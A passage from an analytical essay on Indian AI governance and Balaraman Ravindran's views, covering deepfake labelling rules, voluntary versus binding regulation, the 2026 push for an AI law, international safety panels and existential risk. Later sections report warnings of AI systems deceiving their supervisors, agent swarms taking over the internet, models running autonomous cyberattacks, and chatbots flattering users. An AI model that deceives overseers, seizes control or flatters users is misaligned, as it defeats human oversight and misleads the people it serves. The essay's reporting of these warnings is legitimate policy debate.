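The government followed with binding rules that, according to Nadkarni, have required online platforms since 20 February 2026 to detect and label "synthetically generated information" and restrict it when it is harmful. MeitY later proposed stricter labels that would stay visible throughout a video, and permanent metadata tracing content to the system that made it. Press bodies, including the Editors Guild of India, demanded that MeitY withdraw the draft amendments, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". So even a rule aimed at one harmful use can affect legitimate speech.

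Labels also don't help in some of the worst cases, since a blackmailer can send an image privately to the victim and never post it on a platform. Existing law offers a remedy, and the courts have been using it. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred unauthorised AI imitations of the actor Allu Arjun, and the Bombay High Court indicated that it would protect another actor, Kartik Aaryan. Both men could afford to sue, but a frightened student needs a faster and cheaper remedy.

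### Harms particular to India

Ravindran's concern with caste and regional prejudice, and the bias tests his group built, give him a strong reason not to copy foreign rules. Language is another reason, because a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Tamil, or it may give Tamil speakers worse advice. He said in the podcast that the Global South lacks the datasets and benchmarks to test leading models for its own conditions, and that people do not yet understand what safety means there.

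CeRAI has begun to build such tests. In October 2025 it launched a tool that questions a chatbot as a user would. According to IIT Madras, the launch version had 48 main metrics and more than 400 test cases in several Indian languages. If each case served one metric, that would be about eight cases per metric across all the languages. A set of that size can expose gross failures but is too small to show that a chatbot is nearly as safe in Marathi as in English.

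Indian conditions determine what a good rule would contain, but they are not a reason to prefer voluntary rules to binding ones. Parliament could require tests for caste bias, or tests in every language in which a company offers a product.

### CeRAI's paper on self-regulation

Mohanty, a lawyer who also sat on the July 2025 drafting committee, wrote the fullest defence of voluntary measures from Ravindran's centre. Mohanty interviewed more than a dozen experts, all anonymous, and set five conditions for calling a scheme self-regulation. Joining must be voluntary. The scheme cannot create legal duties, and breaking its rules cannot bring civil or criminal penalties, though an industry body may expel a member. The measures must be flexible, and government and civil society should take part.

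The paper covers principles that a company writes for itself, commitments that companies make jointly or to governments, and technical standards that companies may adopt. Mohanty expects these measures to build trust, free regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses, and produce evidence about how companies behave and where the law has gaps.

Mohanty's interviewees disagreed about the most important question, whether self-regulation is enough for high-risk uses. Some accepted it for all uses, while others insisted on binding rules for dangerous ones. Mohanty recommends classifying uses by risk to decide where self-regulation is appropriate, but whoever defines the classes would still have to settle the dispute.

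Two of the paper's recommendations are hard to reconcile with its definition. One would let the government make participation a condition of public contracts and IndiaAI funding, which would leave a start-up that depends on subsidised computing power little real choice about joining. The other is that industry bodies could hold firms in high-risk sectors to voluntary codes. Expulsion might worry a company that needs its reputation, but it would do little to deter one that intends to misuse AI. Mohanty also describes self-regulation as a complete approach rather than a step towards law, while the Guidelines say that some voluntary measures may later become mandatory.

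Ravindran, who did not write the paper, has made more qualified comments. In January 2025 he called for a "holistic approach" to regulation involving government, industry and academia, according to *Holistic approach needed for AI regulation* (Abhishek and Karthikeya, 2025). That October he said voluntary commitments should be one part of a "multi-pronged approach" that also gives users a role.

### Objections and replies

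Malhotra argues that self-regulation has a bad record in India, citing corruption in the former Medical Council of India and the Satyam and Nirav Modi frauds. But the two frauds were failures of supervision, since Satyam was a listed company and Modi's fraud involved a state-owned bank, and binding law applied to both. Malhotra also cites a more relevant American example, a 2024 review by MIT Technology Review, which found that the White House's voluntary AI pledges had increased safety testing and watermarking but done little for consumer protection.

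Ravindran answers that companies are willing partners. He said in the podcast that they are "not the big bad wolf", and that governments should treat safety as a joint effort and avoid placing blame. Yet he also said that the voluntary commitments at India's AI summit in February 2026 were deliberately "lightweight", and that two companies still declined to sign. If some companies refuse even light commitments, a voluntary system will bind only those that agree to it.

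Sinha argues that the committee offered nothing of substance to fix slow and unpredictable enforcement, which it had itself identified as the main weakness of existing law. Ravindran does not address this criticism in the podcast. The committee calls "timely and consistent enforcement" necessary, but its practical proposals are mostly training and coordination. Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) objects from the opposite direction, arguing that India needs to apply its existing principles rather than invent new ones for AI, since discrimination by gender, for example, is already illegal. If so, the lack of enforcement proposals is more serious, because protection depends on enforcing existing law, and a woman whom an algorithm rejects must first find out that it treated men differently.

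The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the Guidelines give no new rights to people harmed by AI. In The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, it notes that they create no right to a human alternative for essential services and no tribunal for algorithmic harms. Failed biometric matches can already cut people off from food rations, and those people need an official who can override the failed match the same day.

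Ravindran has not replied directly to this either. The committee recommended human oversight at critical points and ways for users to complain, but left companies and agencies to design both. The insurance Ravindran proposed in 2023 could compensate a victim after a failure, but it would not let anyone contest a decision.

Ravindran's views on the government's own use of AI are closer to the critics' than to his committee's. The foundation complains that the Guidelines require no public register of algorithms used in welfare or policing and create no ombudsman. Ravindran and Raju had recommended both in their paper. The Guidelines are a joint text, and this difference is the clearest sign that they don't reliably show what their chairman would have written alone.

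### The turn towards legislation in 2026

The committee member Rahul Matthan stressed in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that it was up to the government to act on the Guidelines (Matthan, 2025). MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said at the launch the government preferred to use existing legislation "wherever possible". He also promised that the government would legislate if the need arose, according to a news report on Singit's website.

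On 13 April 2026 MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group, its version of the coordinating body that the committee had proposed. The committee wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser in charge, but the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group and the adviser is an ordinary member. MeitY's secretary chairs the expert committee, on which Ravindran sits alongside three industry associations. As the Internet Freedom Foundation had warned, these bodies ended up under MeitY's influence.

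Nadkarni points out that the group has no seats for the Reserve Bank, the telecoms regulator or other sector regulators. The omission is odd because the system relies on these regulators to deal with harm. The group's tasks include sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". These categories could become the missing risk classification if the government attaches duties to them.

Within weeks, officials expected the group to go beyond coordination. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that it would push for a single legal framework for all AI companies operating in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. Such a framework could impose duties on developers before anyone has put their models to a particular use, whereas the committee had concentrated on harmful uses.

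By October the government's public position had moved too. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He wanted it to focus on safety and said that legislation alone could not govern AI, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

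Opinion outside government was moving the same way. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) had argued in September for an Indian law that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. The telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecom systems on 30 October without waiting for such a law, according to Rai (2026) in *TRAI & AI*.

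The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. MeitY blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

A law would be consistent with the Guidelines, because the committee had rejected one only "at this stage". The consultation could still end without a law. But when Vaishnaw said that one was warranted, the incident database was still a proposal, and the committee and Ravindran had recommended that the database come first. However, a database of past harm would probably have given little warning of what new models could do.

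Ravindran gave his June interview before the October announcements and did not discuss the April plan in it. His earlier proposals would need a law or binding regulations to take effect, because a voluntary code cannot compel a company to report an incident or guarantee a medical scanner's performance.

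## Existential risk, frontier models and safety in the Global South

Ravindran wants governments to measure AI's effects before they make policy, and he has little patience with arguments about dangers that nobody can yet measure. When the host of Singh and Ravindran's podcast asked in June 2026 for the most overused term in AI safety, he named both "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and "explainability". He chose explainability even though he heads a centre whose first research theme is making AI understandable.

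### Safety and trust at the Delhi summit

At the first of the international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments focused on the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Some Western journalists concluded that the India AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026, had sidelined safety. Ravindran disagrees. He says trust is broader than safety, because AI must be safe and "should also be seen as safe". For example, a diagnostic tool that passes every test doesn't help patients who refuse to let a doctor use it.

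People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and Ravindran worries about this when he discusses chatbots as companions. Being seen as safe is therefore a good aim only for properly tested systems.

Ravindran thinks it would have been wrong to open a summit in the Global South by announcing "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". He said existential risk is "fine as a topic" where people do not depend on AI for basic services. He thinks poorer countries should first get AI into clinics, schools and government offices, and decide on safeguards as they do so.

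The number is rhetoric rather than an estimate, since Ravindran gave no method, source or time period for it. But his argument depends on the risk being small. A health minister from any country could reasonably leave a one-in-a-million danger until the last day of a summit, but not a one-in-twenty danger.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most prominent people warning about AI, gave the opposing view at the same summit. According to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), he said policymakers must pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof that it will happen, and compared it to climate tipping points. Severity can matter even at Ravindran's figure, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths.

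Ravindran also defended the summit by saying that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of its events and discussions dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. The podcast's episode notes list safety, trust and cross-border collaboration instead, leaving out access. His figure could be right even if few sessions were about safety, because it also counts sessions on access, such as those on cheap computing power. He didn't cite a count, and the figure doesn't show how much time went to frontier risks, which was the critics' complaint. He also partly agrees with the critics, since he thinks an exclusive focus on safety might have been "a little counterproductive".

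The documents the summit produced are better evidence. Ravindran chaired its Safe and Trusted AI Working Group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. The members were countries and international organisations, not companies. He recalls debates about wording and mechanisms but no disagreement among the chairs about substance. He says all three believed that regulation should not stifle adoption. That made the work easier, but it also means none of them was pressing for stricter rules.

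The group's first product was the Trusted AI Commons, a repository of benchmarks, testing protocols and good practice for places where money or data are scarce. Ravindran says that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, and that the OECD agreed to highlight the material in its own repositories. But the Commons did not get enough funding to develop anything itself. A health ministry that wants to test a Swahili chatbot for pregnant women could find a test there only if somebody had already built one. Otherwise the Commons can only show that the test is missing, which Ravindran hopes will lead to research funding. In June he expected the repository to be announced soon.

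The second product was a guidance note on the issues that a national AI policy should address, including computing power and skills as well as regulation. Twenty-two countries endorsed it. Ravindran said almost none of them would have supported it if it had been prescriptive. Governments with strict AI laws and governments with none could both sign, so the endorsements show agreement on which issues to address but very little about how to address them. He describes India's Guidelines as one example of how a country could turn the note into policy.

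In a third initiative, research institutes and civil society groups launched the Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit, with the blessing of the IndiaAI Mission but no state backing. For the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, Ravindran wants governments to keep the focus on the Global South and commit more resources to following up.

### Two international panels

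Ravindran has also advised on the International AI Safety Report, the best-known international review of AI risks, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned and Bengio chairs. All three main editions list him as a contributor: the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026).

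Ravindran sits on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report as India's nominee. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member. The panel advises Yoshua Bengio on the content, and its members also promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025).

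Panel members do not necessarily agree with the text. They gave "technical feedback only" on the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), and the 2025 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any individual adviser's views. Ravindran recommends the report as essential reading, "particularly the previous version". He said he disagreed with many things in the current version but did not name them. He was speaking in June 2026, so the version he prefers is presumably the January 2025 edition.

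The balance of risks in that edition is close to Ravindran's. It lists loss of control as one of 13 risks, alongside bias, labour-market disruption and the global divide in AI research. But Bengio also warned there that policymakers will often have to weigh the risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence, which is awkward for Ravindran because he wants to measure first.

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Ravindran to a second panel, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. He and 39 others, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, will serve for three years and review the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks every year. Members serve in a personal capacity, although Ravindran said he was honoured to be "representing India" and "the voice of the Global South", ThePrint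 reported. At the Delhi summit he said that accounts of AI's social effects were all coming "from the west", and asked what was happening in India.

Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Panel Members*). In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (United Nations, 2026). Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

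Ravindran described the panel's job very differently in an interview published in September 2026, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026). He said its goal was to tell policymakers what the evidence shows, without fear-mongering, and "not make any hypothesis". However, a government that acts before the evidence is clear has to rely on a hypothesis.

Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, also dislikes the alarm. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

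### Superintelligence and the September warnings

In December 2025, Ravindran said current technology was probably not the best way to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability (Warrier, 2025, *'TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen'*). He expected more efficient models in the coming decades but was not convinced that they would reach human intelligence "uniformly". For example, AI has beaten the best chess players for 30 years but remains weak at other things. He thought the hype about frontier models would fade because companies would not be able to deliver on it.

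His other objection was that 95% of the AI capability needed to help every student in India already existed, and that the money should go into engineering and "last-mile connectivity". This objection would hold even if superintelligence were easy to build.

He did not rule out catastrophe in that interview. He said that nobody would let automated software decide whether to press the nuclear button, and that giving any automated system full power risks disaster, more so with AI. He concluded that people should never "give up our agency where the risk is high". The same principle underlies the Guidelines' provisions on loss of control.

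Ravindran offered reassurance that humans still have control and can decide whether to give it away. He and Bengio differ most on this point. In a July statement, Bengio cited "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". If an AI system can mislead the people who supervise it, they could lose control without deciding to give it up.

By June 2026, AI models could find software vulnerabilities and carry out multistep attacks on their own. Ravindran compared such developments to "black swan events", which people fail to anticipate however much they plan. He found these capabilities alarming only "if we are complacent", because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. He expected short-term disruption, then a "new equilibrium" in which all code goes through an automated search for vulnerabilities.

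That is plausible for new software from a well-staffed company. It is less comforting for a hospital running old, unmaintained programs, since an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. The surprise is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts, including his own. In the same podcast he said AI was not ready to act independently in people's jobs, and that he was not sure it would be in his lifetime.

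The argument intensified in September. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He called for slower development, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, had said earlier in the year that the technology was "now extremely dangerous".

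In the first part of a two-part interview (Warrier, 2026, *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*), Ravindran said there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", because people would have to make "a long set of decisions" before anything happened in the real world.

A long chain of decisions protects against disaster if each can independently stop the process. If disaster required ten decisions to go wrong, and each had an even chance of doing so, all ten would go wrong about once in a thousand times. But the decisions may not be independent. For instance, competition between companies could make every decision hastier. Ravindran said in the second part that his biggest fear was that humans would "rush to deploy it before AI is ready".

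He also called the frightening story about AI "a narrative set by the West because they want to control a moat", meaning a business advantage that keeps competitors out. He believes Western countries want to keep their superiority by scaring others away from using AI.

This view has some merit, since leading companies could gain from expensive safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also accept that the AI leaders' motives may be self-serving, but they argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The moat theory is less convincing when applied to the use of AI, because companies that sell AI lose money if they frighten customers away.

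Alarm about AI also comes from outside the West and the companies. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, and Ressa, from the Philippines, said in July that the risks "to our species" were too high. In India, Prathosh AP of the Indian Institute of Science gave a classroom talk that went viral, and *'A civilisational crisis'* (Aravind, 2026) followed it up with an interview. Prathosh asked what "moat" humans would have left once AI could do their work. His fear arose in India and is about work and purpose, not extinction.

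Ravindran's published remarks on slowing AI down are mixed. He dismisses talk of doom, but he also asks what economic value superintelligence would have and says that pushing for it without an answer will cause "all kinds of challenges". He wants governments to provide legal guardrails and clear rules on liability, and companies to develop the technology that enforces them. These remarks neither support nor oppose Amodei's slowdown.

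In December 2025, Ravindran expected frontier models to fall short of the hype. The cyber-capable models of 2026 have weakened that part of his case, and by June he admitted that people "were not actually expecting" what the newest ones could do to software.

His point about uneven ability still holds, because a model that is expert at finding software flaws may be bad at politics. Such skills also do not show that AI will escape human control. But they make it harder to dismiss the danger by arguing that the necessary abilities are a long way off.

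### Haste, companionship and jobs

Ravindran worries that people will deploy finished models too hastily, while Amodei wants companies to slow the development of new ones. A hospital could wait a year before letting an AI system make diagnoses even if development continued at full speed, but that delay would not protect against a model that causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

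When the podcast host asked which risk gets too little attention, Ravindran named the human response to AI, especially emotional dependence. In December 2025 he had already called people's emotional connection with AI models "very scary" because they read empathy into an algorithm that produces words. He has since mentioned AI-related psychosis and the effects on children. He also described a study in which people who had been rude to someone on social media became less likely to apologise after discussing the incident with an AI model, because its replies endorsed their behaviour.

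These harms can build up without any malfunction. A chatbot that always takes the user's side may be working as its developer intended, and the user may like it more for that. Ravindran compares the situation to the early years of social media, when few people thought about how it would change society. He doesn't claim to know whether AI will make people more isolated. He wants researchers to find out now rather than wait until somebody has dealt with existential risk, because he says there are enough people to study both.

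His views on jobs are more mixed. In December he predicted that India's software companies would no longer hire 400,000 to 500,000 computer science graduates, and that the IT company TCS would stop recruiting students in large numbers. He was most worried about people in their forties, who would have to retrain without the expertise that protects those at the top. He was not worried about the young, because he expected AI to make it cheaper to start a company and to create jobs nobody can yet imagine.

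His example was TikTok, which he said had given perhaps a couple of million people a livelihood. The example is not very reassuring, since India banned the app in 2020. It also doesn't show that the people who lose jobs will get the new ones. For example, a 45-year-old programmer with a mortgage may not benefit from a start-up that employs three recent graduates.

By June, Ravindran was calling job displacement a safety issue. If AI takes over a role before it can act reliably on its own, the worker loses a job and the public gets a worse service. This links his concern about employment to his fear of adopting AI too quickly, and it gives employers a reason to keep experienced staff even where software looks cheaper.

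### Should India build frontier models?

When the podcast host said that a small number of countries control the most capable models, Ravindran corrected her: "Two countries." The two hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Ravindran said India should "try to join those two countries if at all possible", rather than only negotiate for access. This position seems to conflict with his doubts about ever-larger models.

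The two positions are compatible if the models serve different purposes. In December he was asking how to get useful products from AI, and a giant model is an expensive way to help a schoolchild. In June, after models had become able to attack software, he was talking about national security. A country can reasonably want a frontier model to protect its power grid even if it thinks such models are a poor investment for its schools.

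But the IndiaAI Mission's budget would have to pay for both, and it already has to cover computing power, data, skills and safety work as well as models. India would also be joining a race whose purpose Ravindran questions, and a third competitor would make any agreement to slow down harder to reach. For now the choice is partly theoretical. Analysts told CNA in *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) that India is not yet pushing the frontier, and that wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern.

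Ravindran thinks India should work out safe procedures for using foreign models rather than wait for sovereign models, which it would build and control itself. He said it was unclear whether India's homegrown models could find software vulnerabilities, because their developers had not concentrated on that at first. He also wants India to use its large market as leverage for access to foreign models. He expects governments to control much of that access, so India would have to negotiate with other countries as well as with companies. He said he was "a little lost" in the politics of this.

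Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another route. Ravindran calls them a net positive for safety, but he finds it "even more concerning" that some of them seem to have significant cyber capabilities. An Indian bank can use a downloadable model to check its own code without a foreign company's permission, but criminals can use the same model.

Researchers at CeRAI and the Wadhwani School, two of the institutions Ravindran heads, have urged India to rely less on large models and develop smaller, specialised and multilingual ones. They made the case in a white paper on "frugal AI", according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026). They want the most public value for the least computing power, energy and money. The paper closely matches Ravindran's preference in December 2025 for many models that are each good at different things,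 though it is not a personal statement by him.

Frugal models could serve many schools and clinics well. They would also meet the security need if a small model trained to find software flaws could do so as well as the best American and Chinese systems. Otherwise, India would have to pay for its own frontier model or keep depending on other countries for part of its defence.
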